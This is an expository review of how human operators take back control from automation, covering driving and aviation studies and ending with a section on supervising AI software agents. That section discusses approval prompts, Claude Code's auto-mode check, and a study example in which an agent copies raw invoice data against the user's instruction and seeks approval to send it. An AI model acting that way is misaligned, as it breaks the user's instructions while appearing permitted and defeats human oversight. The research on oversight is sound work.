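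No group drove manually, so it is hard to say how many of the collisions the automation caused. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* did compare automated with manual driving. With the automation, drivers made their first relevant maneuver later and with less time left before a collision. There was no consistent difference in how soon they first looked at a pedestrian.

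Designers have four main ways to keep operators more engaged, each with a cost:

| Remedy | What the operator does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring requests | Watches closely for a short time | Interruptions, often for nothing |
| One retained decision | Chooses between options | Slower decisions and some worse ones |
| Periodic manual control | Does the whole task for a while | Lost benefit of automation, and extra handovers |
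| Adaptive automation | Does more or less, depending on their state | Wrong or surprising switches |

### Requests to monitor

A monitoring request asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover may follow, whereas in a two-stage warning a takeover always follows. A car can give a monitoring request from its map alone, for instance before every pedestrian crossing.

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with 38 people who played a tablet game while a simulated car drove them through a town. At two of five crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle and the car requested a takeover with a time budget of 5 seconds. In one drive, the car also said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each crossing.

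With the monitoring requests, drivers braked 1.86 seconds after the takeover request on average, compared with 2.30 seconds without them. Lu and colleagues show why the difference of 0.44 seconds is worth having. For a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared,

extra speed lost = 8 × 0.44 ≈ 3.5 m/s ≈ 13 km/h

Drivers also rated their workload lower (21 against 27 out of 100), even though three of the five requests interrupted their game unnecessarily. Perhaps a request to look up is less stressful than a sudden demand to brake. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred the system with monitoring requests.

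In the last drive, the car prompted drivers to monitor but issued no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said they had relied on the takeover request, although they had been warned in the instructions that it would come only if the car detected the danger. The other drivers braked later than they had after their second takeover request (2.37 against 1.82 seconds).

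So drivers had learned to respond to the request instead of to the pedestrians. A monitoring request that names the danger and the driver's job, such as "Watch for pedestrians. Be ready to brake," might help, but this experiment used only the general wording.

Requests that lead to nothing can also lose their effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, reviewed video of the same drivers. Everyone looked up at every request, but not everyone prepared to act. After two requests without pedestrians, three of six drivers got their hands ready at the third request, and none of four got their feet ready. After two real takeovers, all three drivers got their hands ready and all four got their feet ready. These groups are tiny, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from repeated false alarms.

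Drivers who were better prepared responded faster. At the second takeover, those with a foot already over the brake took 1.20 seconds on average to respond, while those with their feet far from the pedals took 2.00 seconds. A designer who checks only whether drivers look up would miss this difference.

### Leaving one decision with the operator

An autopilot could propose two safe ways around another aircraft, a right turn and a descent, and let the pilot choose. To choose sensibly, the pilot has to look at the traffic and the weather, which they would also need to know about if the autopilot failed a minute later. Deciding whether to overtake a truck could similarly make a driver look at the road and traffic. Choosing the cabin temperature would keep the driver busy, but they would learn nothing about the road from it.

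The best support comes from the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people who kept more control lost less situation awareness. ANR's *Decoding and monitoring operators' cognitive states*, a summary of the French project BLADE, reports that people in the laboratory could tell their good decisions from their bad ones more easily when they were active than when they were passive. It also reports that people who doubted their own decisions were more likely to accept a machine's choice, even when it might be wrong. An operator who never decides anything may therefore become a poor judge of the machine's decisions as well.

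Neither result shows that leaving the operator one decision is enough to improve a later takeover. That decision also has to have real consequences. In Ueda and colleagues' cursor experiment, people who kept steering still felt in control when the computer removed 90% of their error, even though their own steering had got worse.

Suppose the autopilot picks the better maneuver in 98% of conflicts and pilots pick it in 95%. Leaving the choice to pilots would result in three more worse choices per hundred conflicts. That may be acceptable if the autopilot offers only safe options, so that a worse choice means a longer route rather than a collision. The autopilot also needs a default for when the pilot doesn't answer in time, but pilots who mostly let the default happen will only be monitoring again.

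### Periodic manual control

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impossible. Of the four remedies, only this one directly maintains manual skill. It also refreshes the operator's picture of the process.

The evidence from driving is indirect. In the meta-analysis of takeover times, people responded about a second faster the second time they took over. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, drivers braked 0.24 seconds sooner at the second takeover request than at the first. But these gains occurred within a single session, among people who knew that another request might come, so they are only weak evidence of what ten minutes of driving each week would do.

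Practice with one problem may also fail to prepare people for a different one. Halfway through the drive, the car had drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 test-track drivers with the written manual had done nothing. Fifteen minutes later, although all 16 had seen that the car could make mistakes, five hit the garbage bag. Likewise, a few easy landings would not have prepared the pilots of Air France flight 447 to fly by hand at high altitude. Manual periods should therefore include the kinds of control that a failure would require, with a simulator for the dangerous ones.

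While the operator practices, the automation's benefits are lost, and every practice period needs a handover of its own. Suppose that practice lowers the chance of a failed emergency takeover from 10% to 6%, and that operators make 20 practice handovers for every emergency. The break-even rate of practice handovers that go wrong is

(0.10 − 0.06) / 20 = 0.002

If a failed practice handover is as serious as a failed handover in an emergency, practice is worthwhile only when fewer than one practice handover in 500 fails. A calm, empty stretch of road is the obvious place to practice.

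### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does as the operator's state or workload changes. It can take tasks from an overloaded pilot, as in Vogl and colleagues' experiment with US Army aviators, or give tasks back to a bored one.

*Adaptive automation* describes a simulator experiment in which automation switched on or off when visual distraction began or ended. Turning automatic steering on whenever the driver looks away keeps the car in its lane, but also makes looking away safer and more tempting. Turning it off gives the driver a reason to look back, but returns control when they are least ready for it.

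The approach also depends heavily on the eye tracker, which in the experiment sometimes lost sight of the driver's eyes and had more trouble with some people than with others. A filter with intervals of 1.5 and 4.5 seconds allowed for short gaps such as blinks, but such a filter also delays the response to real distraction. Each drive lasted under six minutes, with no other traffic, so the experiment can't show what happens when a wrong switch coincides with a hazard.

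An unexpected switch can confuse the operator about who is in control. Reducing the machine's share of control gradually, or asking the operator before switching, would make surprises less likely. But asking takes time, and an overloaded pilot has little attention to spare for the question.

### Estimating readiness

To adapt to the operator, a system needs an estimate of their state. Researchers use several kinds of signals:

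| Signal | What the sensor picks up | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the operator looks, and for how long | A camera that loses the eyes, or an operator who looks but doesn't expect to act |
| Pupils | How wide they are and how fast they open | Changes in light |
| Heart | Variation in the time between beats | Movement and missed beats |
| Skin | Small changes in conductance caused by sweat | Heat, movement or an unrelated surprise |
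| Brain | Electrical activity (EEG) or oxygen in the blood (near-infrared sensors) | Movement and poor contact with the scalp |

The simplest estimates are fixed rules. In the test-track experiments, for example, drivers in the first reminder group got a reminder when they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or mostly looked away for 12 seconds. A person watching a video of the driver applied the rule, so the experiment did not test whether a computer could. More elaborate systems use machine learning. Researchers record the signals before many takeovers, score how well each takeover went, and fit a model that predicts the score from the signals. If they score only speed, the model will count a driver who brakes quickly for no good reason as ready.

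Heart signals show how fragile such estimates can be. A common measure, RMSSD, is the typical change from one interval between heartbeats to the next:

RMSSD = √(Σ (interval_{i+1} − interval_i)² / (N − 1))

where N is the number of intervals. It usually falls under mental strain. Take four intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds (ms). The changes are 50, −60 and 50 ms, so RMSSD is about 54 ms. If the sensor misses one beat and merges the middle two intervals into one of 1,640 ms, RMSSD jumps to about 820 ms. The operator would look extremely relaxed because of a loose wristband.

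In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded heart, skin and brain signals from 38 drivers in a simulator. All of them took over both when a pedestrian walked out and stopped in the road and when a crashed car blocked the left lane. Before each takeover, they either had no extra task, held a conversation or did a memory test.

The type of hazard affected driving the most. Drivers needed about 15 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to clear the crashed car, and the extra tasks did not significantly change these times. Some of the difference may reflect the different maneuvers the two situations require, or practice, since the pedestrian came earlier in the session. The type of hazard had no clear effect on workload ratings or on the heart and skin signals.

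The extra tasks did affect some signals, though often in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. Drivers rated the takeover as less demanding after the memory test than after doing nothing. They also showed fewer skin responses with either task, and blood oxygen at the front of the brain was lower in two of the task conditions. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching automation with nothing else to do is itself a strain, and that a light, structured task might keep drivers steadier. If so, idle monitoring is the wrong baseline for a system that judges whether a driver is calm and ready.

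The signals are too unreliable to establish this. Drivers had fewer skin responses in total during the tasks, but the number per minute did not differ significantly, so the recordings without a task may have been longer. Heart rate variability did not differ clearly overall. It averaged around 195 ms in the no-task pedestrian condition, several times the usual value for healthy adults at rest. The researchers discarded a recording only if successive intervals between heartbeats differed by more than 2.5 seconds, a threshold that would not catch most missed beats.

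The BLADE project studied readiness through three states: control, attention and confidence. Its laboratory experiments with adult volunteers combined EEG, eye tracking and machine learning. ANR reports that people felt more in control of events they could predict and perceived them more clearly, and that algorithms could decode those events better from brain signals. The experiment by Bonnet and colleagues on prediction and timing came from the same project.

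Researchers could tell from EEG where in space a person was attending, even when the person's eyes didn't move. How fast people's pupils widened helped show whether they were concentrating on one place or dividing their attention among several. Pupil size also let an algorithm predict how confident people were in their decisions.

Pupil measurement seems the easiest of these methods to use in a car or cockpit, since a camera can do it without touching the operator. But the summary gives no accuracy figures, and the constantly changing light in a moving car also affects pupil size. Nor does the summary describe a system that used these signals to adjust automation during a real task, which was the project's long-term aim. For now, the signals seem more useful for comparing designs in a laboratory than for deciding when to hand over control.

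### How these remedies fail

Operators can learn to satisfy a reminder without paying more attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. At the time, the system checked for attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

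The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group.) Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while escalations fell by 64%. The share of reminders that escalated therefore changed by a factor of

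0.36 / 1.26 ≈ 0.29

Measured by that share alone, the improvement was about 71%, but over the month drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else. They had learned when the reminder would come and how to end it. Reminders at less regular intervals would be harder to anticipate but might also be more annoying.

Drivers usually responded to the reminder with a *token input*, a small nudge of the wheel that stopped the reminder but did not help the driving. About half of the warnings came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, which must have encouraged drivers to treat nudging as a formality. Requiring a nudge can even cause the handover it is meant to prepare drivers for. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver recalled that the system shut off when they forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or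 on a phone call. Another found it hard to get Autopilot to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching it off.

A short trial can miss these habits. In IIHS's earlier study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement within a month. Designers should compare early and late weeks of use, and look at what operators do just after a reminder as well as how fast they respond.

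Drivers can also score well on gaze and still respond late. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) found that takeover requests on public roads drew drivers' eyes away from the road and toward the instrument cluster. Those drivers would do well on a score that rewards any quick glance at the display. The test-track drivers who watched the garbage bag until the collision would have passed even a score for looking at the road.

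Before validating a finished design, designers can record when the operator first looks at each hazard and when they first act on it. If operators look late, a reminder or a better-placed signal may help. If they look early but still act late, they probably expect the machine to act, and the design needs to make clear that it won't.

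## Testing whether operators can take control, not only whether they feel in control

An operator can feel in control of a system, trust it and like using it, yet still fail to take over from it. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, drivers who hit the obstacle reported more trust in the car than those who avoided it. Players in Le Guillou's cooking game trusted their partner more when they saw its intentions, but didn't score higher. Psychologists dispute what intentional binding measures, so it can't replace a takeover test either.

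A designer therefore has to measure felt control, trust, acceptance and takeover performance separately. *Trust* is whether operators expect the system to do its job, and *acceptance* is whether they are willing to use it. *Takeover performance* is how well they do the job when they have to take over. A pilot may accept an autopilot because the airline requires it, without trusting it. A driver may trust a car's automation and still switch it off because of the beeping. If a designer averages the four into one score, a gain in trust can hide slower takeovers.

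*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) directly compared drivers' sense of control with their performance. The 24 participants steered a simulated car that overtook traffic with the help of automation. Once in every automated trial, the automation directed the car toward a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, who had to prevent the crash. After each trial, drivers rated how much control, trust, safety and responsibility they felt from 1 to 10.

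Slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. The ratings had no detectable relation to how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. Drivers reacted faster and felt more in control when they and the automation turned the wheel together than when control switched between them, so complacency doesn't explain the link well. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If so, a near miss could leave a driver feeling more in control than an early, gentle correction would. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the participants were all young people from one university's community.

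### Four combinations of feeling and control

The psychologist Daniel Wegner distinguished doing something from feeling that you are doing it. *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, an Association for Psychological Science report on one of his talks, retells his story of a man in Paris whose apartment overlooked the Eiffel Tower. He knew the tower's lights came on at exactly 6 p.m., so he flipped a light switch then and seemed to his guests to have lit the tower. Wegner used the term "illusion of control" for feeling that you caused something when you didn't. The opposite happens with a Ouija board, when people push the pointer without feeling that they are moving it.

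For a supervisor, what they *could* do matters more than what they just did, so the four combinations look slightly different:

| | Operator feels in control | Operator doesn't feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator can control the outcome** | Justified confidence: the driver steers and the car follows | Unrecognized control: the driver could brake but thinks the car won't allow it, and hesitates |
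| **Operator can't control the outcome** | Illusion of control: the driver turns a wheel that the car is ignoring | Recognized lack of control: the driver knows that steering has failed and looks for another way to stop |

A questionnaire can measure whether operators feel in control, but not whether they can take control. To test that, the designer has to give them the controls and see what happens.

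Actual control also has two parts, which George and colleagues call authority and ability. Authority means the machine obeys the operator, and ability means the operator can use the controls to get the right result. On Air France flight 447, the pilots had authority because the control surfaces followed their inputs throughout. They lacked ability, partly because they didn't know the aircraft had stalled. Checking that a steering wheel overrides the automation therefore tests only authority.

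### The flash that made people feel in control

An illusion of control is easy to create. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key once per trial to brake a black circle sliding across a screen, trying to stop it near a goal. On 86% of trials, the key had no effect on the brake and the computer stopped the circle at a random point near the goal. The researchers told participants that such trials existed, but not which ones.

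On half of these automatic trials, the circle briefly turned white when the participant pressed the key. The flash had nothing to do with the braking. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how far they felt they had stopped the circle themselves. Each of the three experiments had 24 new participants:

| Condition | Who stopped the circle | Rating without flash | Rating with flash |
|---|---|---|---|
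| Experiment 1: circle flashes at the keypress | Computer | 5.82 | 6.08 |
| Experiment 1: circle flashes at random | Computer | 5.91 | 5.54 |
| Experiment 2: circle flashes at the keypress | Computer | 5.07 | 5.51 |
| Experiment 2: a square flashes above the circle at the keypress | Computer | 4.97 | 5.16 (not significant) |
| Experiment 3: brake responds after 100 ms | Participant | 6.44 | 6.30 |
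| Experiment 3: brake responds after 500 ms | Participant | 4.11 | 4.18 |

Participants felt more in control when the flash came from the circle and coincided with their keypress. A random flash made them feel less in control, so the effect wasn't just due to the flash catching their attention. The flash didn't change when they pressed the key, and the circle didn't stop closer to the goal.

The effect was small. In the first experiment, people gave an average of 6.80 on the trials where their key really worked, so the flash closed about a quarter of the gap between automatic and manual control:

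(6.08 − 5.82) / (6.80 − 5.82) ≈ 27%

In the second experiment it closed about 31%. More strikingly, people felt a good deal of control even without a flash, though they had done nothing to stop the circle. *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, an earlier study by Nakashima and Kumada, offers an explanation. When an object slows gradually, people can't tell exactly when the braking began, and when it stops near their goal, the result looks like what they intended.

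People who controlled the circle with a half-second delay gave lower ratings than people who didn't control it at all. The comparison is rough, because these were different participants and people probably rate each trial relative to the others in the session. Still, it shows that inferring actual control from a rating would be unsafe.

Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped most among people whose feeling of control was reduced most by automation (a correlation of 0.43). This is weaker evidence than it seems because they calculated both quantities by subtracting the same no-flash rating, so random variation in that rating would make them correlate even if they were unrelated.

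### Is an illusion of control useful or misleading?

Such a design could help because people may watch a machine more closely if they feel in control of it, as Wen and colleagues argue in their review of driving automation. A harmless flash could then make them more ready to take over. An illusion of control can also please people. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites a study in which people were more satisfied with their social media feeds when they had a control setting, whether or not it worked.

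Some deception in design is meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) call this "benevolent deception" in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*. They argue that it is common in practice and that researchers have neglected it because deception has a bad reputation.

The argument against giving operators an illusory sense of control is that they act on what they believe. Nakashima and Kumada themselves warn that people with this illusion might behave carelessly and cause accidents, and that designers might be deceiving them. A driver who wrongly thinks the car is responding to the wheel may keep steering instead of switching the automation off. Operators who felt in control may also accept blame, or be blamed by others, for something they couldn't have prevented.

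Outsiders can also wrongly believe that operators are in control. The philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that inspection records and other visible signs of oversight can make human control look meaningful when nobody is exercising it.

Both arguments can be right about different systems. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Responsibility and the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post from a Utrecht University project, gives the example of traffic-light buttons that do nothing except make pedestrians feel in control. A pedestrian who believes the button works still waits for the green light, so the false belief does little harm. But an operator who may have to take over needs to know which controls work.

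The evidence doesn't justify giving operators who supervise automation an illusion of control. The flash experiments measured how much control participants felt they had, but included no takeovers. Participants also had to press a key on every trial, whereas a supervisor may do nothing for an hour. In a fair test, the computer would sometimes fail to brake, and participants would have to stop the circle with a second key. Researchers would then compare how often people did so in time with and without the flash. The flash would be justified only if it improved these takeovers, regardless of how much control people felt.

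A designer can also keep the response to a keypress without deceiving the operator. The flash correctly shows that the computer registered the keypress, and is misleading only because it suggests that the keypress stopped the circle. A display could show "Input received. Autopilot still steering." This may make operators feel less in control than an unexplained flash would, but it gives them the information they need to take over.

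### A test procedure

To test whether a display announcing a car's next maneuver improves takeovers, a designer should compare three randomly assigned groups who face the same hazards. One drives with the automation and the display, one with the automation alone, and one manually. Comparing the first two groups measures the display's effect, and comparing the last two measures how much harm the automation does without the display. George and colleagues included manual driving, but always as the first trial, so practice could explain a difference between it and the later automated trials.

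Each participant's first fault should come without warning, because people who have seen one fault are likely to expect another. George and colleagues told drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight automated trials. They could still compare two ways of sharing the steering, but we can learn little from their results about drivers who have never seen the car make a mistake. Tests should include silent faults, such as the automation failing to detect a motorcyclist, as well as faults that trigger a takeover request.

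*Wrong announcements.* As in the earlier test with a simulated aircraft, the display should sometimes announce one maneuver while the car performs another. If people with the display notice the error later than people without it, they are watching the message instead of the road. Suppose that 10% of takeovers fail without the display, 6% fail when the display is right and 30% fail when it is wrong. If *w* is the share of takeovers in which it is wrong, the display helps only when

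0.06 × (1 − w) + 0.30 × w < 0.10, or equivalently w < 1/6 ≈ 17%

The designer has to estimate *w* for takeover announcements alone. A display that is right 99% of the time in ordinary driving could be wrong much more often in an emergency, because a camera fault that makes a takeover necessary may also corrupt the announcement.

Tests should include long quiet periods, with some participants meeting their first fault after five minutes and others after an hour. Many experiments are much too short for this. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), the takeover request came only 30 to 60 seconds after each session began. What participants do while they wait also matters. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* points out that assigned memory tests, which are easy to standardize, may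 not represent what drivers do in real automated cars. Participants could bring their own phones instead.

Wen and colleagues suggest introducing a small error, such as a slight drift, and seeing whether the driver corrects it. A designer could use this to check on drivers during the quiet period without asking them anything. Wen and colleagues propose it as a measure of how much control the driver feels, but it may be more useful as a sign that the driver is still following what the car does. The errors have to be rare, or they will keep the driver alert and spoil the quiet period.

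For each fault, the designer should record four stages:

| Stage | What to record | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the start of the fault until the operator looks at it, and afterwards what they thought was wrong | An operator who saw the problem but expected the machine to solve it |
| First input | Time from the start of the fault to the first deliberate control input | A quick input in the wrong direction |
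| Quality of control | Smallest safety margin, hardest braking and steering, and whether the maneuver was suitable | An operator who was lucky with the traffic |
| Recovery | Time until the vehicle is back within safe limits and stays there | Hard braking that endangered the car behind |

The choice of when to start timing can change the measured takeover time. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a driving experiment in which the researchers started timing when the spoken takeover message ended, so the takeover time leaves out the extra time a longer message takes. The researchers also sensibly measured how often drivers complied with the request at all, separately from how fast they did it.

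Safety tests also have to keep failures in the data. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of their 513 takeovers because drivers had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched the car to manual. This was reasonable because they were trying to predict takeover performance from drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity, but in a safety test, forgetting the button would be one of the most important results.

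These drivers' ratings show why opinions need to be recorded separately from performance. Characteristics such as gender, patience and trust predicted how much more or less time drivers wanted for the takeover, and adding measures of awareness and spare capacity hardly improved the prediction. A driver's report that there was enough time may therefore reflect temperament more than the handover itself.

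The designer should ask operators how much they trust the automation and how in control they feel, both before the first fault and after it. The earlier questions should be mixed in with other routine ones. An accident will probably change the answers, so ratings collected only afterwards can't show what the operator believed when the fault occurred.

### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

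A simulator is the only safe place to make a car steer at a motorcyclist. It can also repeat the same fault for every participant, so it is the best place to test whether a display caused an improvement. But a simulator can't expose participants to real danger, and a session of an hour or two can't reproduce months of faultless driving. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, an on-road study from 2026, treats simulators and real driving as complements for this reason.

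A *test track* adds a real car, with its brakes and the forces on the driver's body. The hazards can be based on actual accidents. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* took one of its scenarios from a crash in October 2022, in which a car with Level 2 automation moved onto a curved motorway exit without slowing down. The researchers tested cars from two manufacturers on a curve and with a stationary obstacle. But drivers know that they are on a track and may assume that someone has made it safe.

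Records from deployed systems show what people do outside staged experiments. According to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, one analysis of California's testing program for autonomous vehicles covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes. Such counts are hard to interpret unless they distinguish disengagements by the system, which create a problem, from those by the human, who may have switched off the automation early to prevent one.

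*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from ordinary roads. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 automation, with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before the automation disengaged to ten seconds after. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another car, without a planned turn, lane change or stop at a light.

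In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. A takeover time measured from disengagement would be negative for these drivers. Most had no takeover request to respond to, so the designer needs to measure from another point, such as when the hazard became visible.

The safety margin often kept shrinking after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured it as time to collision, the time until the car would hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

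The reason is partly mechanical. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the time to collision is s/c. It starts to rise only when the driver slows down, relative to the car ahead, by more than

c² / s

When a driver is 20 meters behind a car moving at constant speed and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the driver must brake harder than 1.25 m/s² for it to start rising. Braking at 1 m/s² is a deliberate input, but the time to collision keeps falling at first. A test therefore has to measure recovery as well as the first input. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the gap had stopped closing, for at least a second. They estimated that half of these conflicts were resolved within about 2.1 seconds, but roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five.

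These figures don't show that taking over was a mistake. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done next. Across the reviewed takeovers with a closing gap, the median of the shortest time to collision after disengagement was 8.7 seconds, so most weren't close calls. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driving system, and they may not be typical drivers. The recordings also contain no ratings of trust or felt control.

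The collection also has a more basic gap in that it includes only takeovers, so it omits drivers who should have taken over but didn't. Aviation investigators looking for events like flight 447 face the same difficulty, since a crew that handles a fault without trouble may leave little trace. Simulators can fill this gap because the experimenter knows about every fault.

### How many handovers are enough

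The 3/n rule given earlier for missed events applies to failed handovers too. It approximates the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent handovers would all succeed only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10% after 30 handovers without a failure, and about 1% after 300. A system that fails in one handover out of 20 would still complete 30 without a failure 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). If one handover fails during the test, the designer needs about 470 handovers instead of 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

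The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, but handovers by the same person aren't. If 5% of drivers don't understand the takeover signal and always fail, while everyone else always succeeds, a test with 30 drivers has a 21% chance of including none of the 5%. Having each driver take over ten times produces 300 handovers, but the chance of missing the problem is still 21%.

Most cases are less extreme. If each person takes over *m* times and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes for the same person, the effective number of handovers is roughly

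n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 30 people, ten handovers each and a correlation of 0.3 between handovers by the same person, the 300 handovers count as only about 81 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate is 3.6% instead of 1%. When nobody fails, the results can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count people rather than handovers. In the simulator study of adaptive time budgets, for example, 57 drivers took over nine times each without a collision. Counting all 513 takeovers gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the collision rate, but counting drivers gives about 5%.

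Practice is another reason to count people rather than handovers. Drivers respond faster the second time, so a driver's tenth handover in an afternoon of testing is a poor predictor of their first after months of uneventful driving. To show that fewer than 1% of first, unexpected handovers fail, the designer needs to test about 300 people.

The road data show the same effect on a larger scale. Wang and Zhou give a range of 75.6% to 80.9% for their figure of 78.5%, allowing for many takeovers coming from the same drivers. If this is a 95% interval, it is as wide as about 920 independent takeovers would give, less than half of the 2,031 they analyzed.

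No experiment is large enough to measure very rare failures. Showing that fewer than one handover in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 independent handovers without a failure. A manufacturer can collect that many only from cars in use, so it has to keep recording handovers after the system goes on sale, including those in which the driver never responded.

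## Handing control back from AI agents that work in software

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by editing files, running commands or clicking through web pages. A developer might leave one alone for an hour to fix a fault in an online shop. That developer is an operator too, and may have to take over when the agent goes wrong.

People supervise agents mainly by reviewing the plan, approving single steps, answering the agent's questions, interrupting it and checking the result. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype built at Microsoft Research, combines all five. The agent first writes a list of steps, which the user can edit and has to accept. It then works in a web browser that the user can take over at any moment. Actions that can't do lasting harm, such as scrolling, go ahead without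 approval. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether approval is needed.

Developers also restrict what an agent may do before they give it a task, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

### What differs from a cockpit or a car

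A software agent can usually wait for the operator to respond. If it is about to delete a file, it can leave the file until morning, whereas a car at 120 km/h reaches the roadworks whether or not the driver responds. Takeover time therefore matters much less than it does in driving, and the quality of the operator's decision matters more.

An agent can also work for much longer than a drive between two motorway exits takes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops. But the longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who returns after 45 minutes has a lot to catch up on, and may also be supervising several other agents.

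Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions by agents of many kinds, and Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones, and the operator would have to find them among the rest.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how carefully people read the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and once per session replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

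The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its product, auto mode, which replaces most approvals with an automatic check and blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers' results fit Bainbridge's point about watching for rare events.

Auto mode can also hand control back to the user, because Claude Code can return to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A user who hasn't reviewed any commands for an hour then has to judge one just after the automation has run into trouble. The first request should therefore list what the check blocked and why.

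Some requests are hard for even a careful person to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

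In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups saw different amounts of information. Discrimination, the measure used earlier for pilots' vetoes, is here the difference between the approval rates for requests that broke the instructions and those that didn't.

| What the request showed | Wrong requests approved | Right requests approved | Discrimination | Median time |
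|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people with either of the two fullest displays still approved 7 of 30 wrong requests.

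Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the wrong requests, far more than the testers in Anthropic's study. The volunteers had nothing else to do, and every second request was wrong. A developer who is busy with other work and sees one dangerous command in hundreds is in a much worse position to spot it.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Reviewing code can't replace reviewing actions, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

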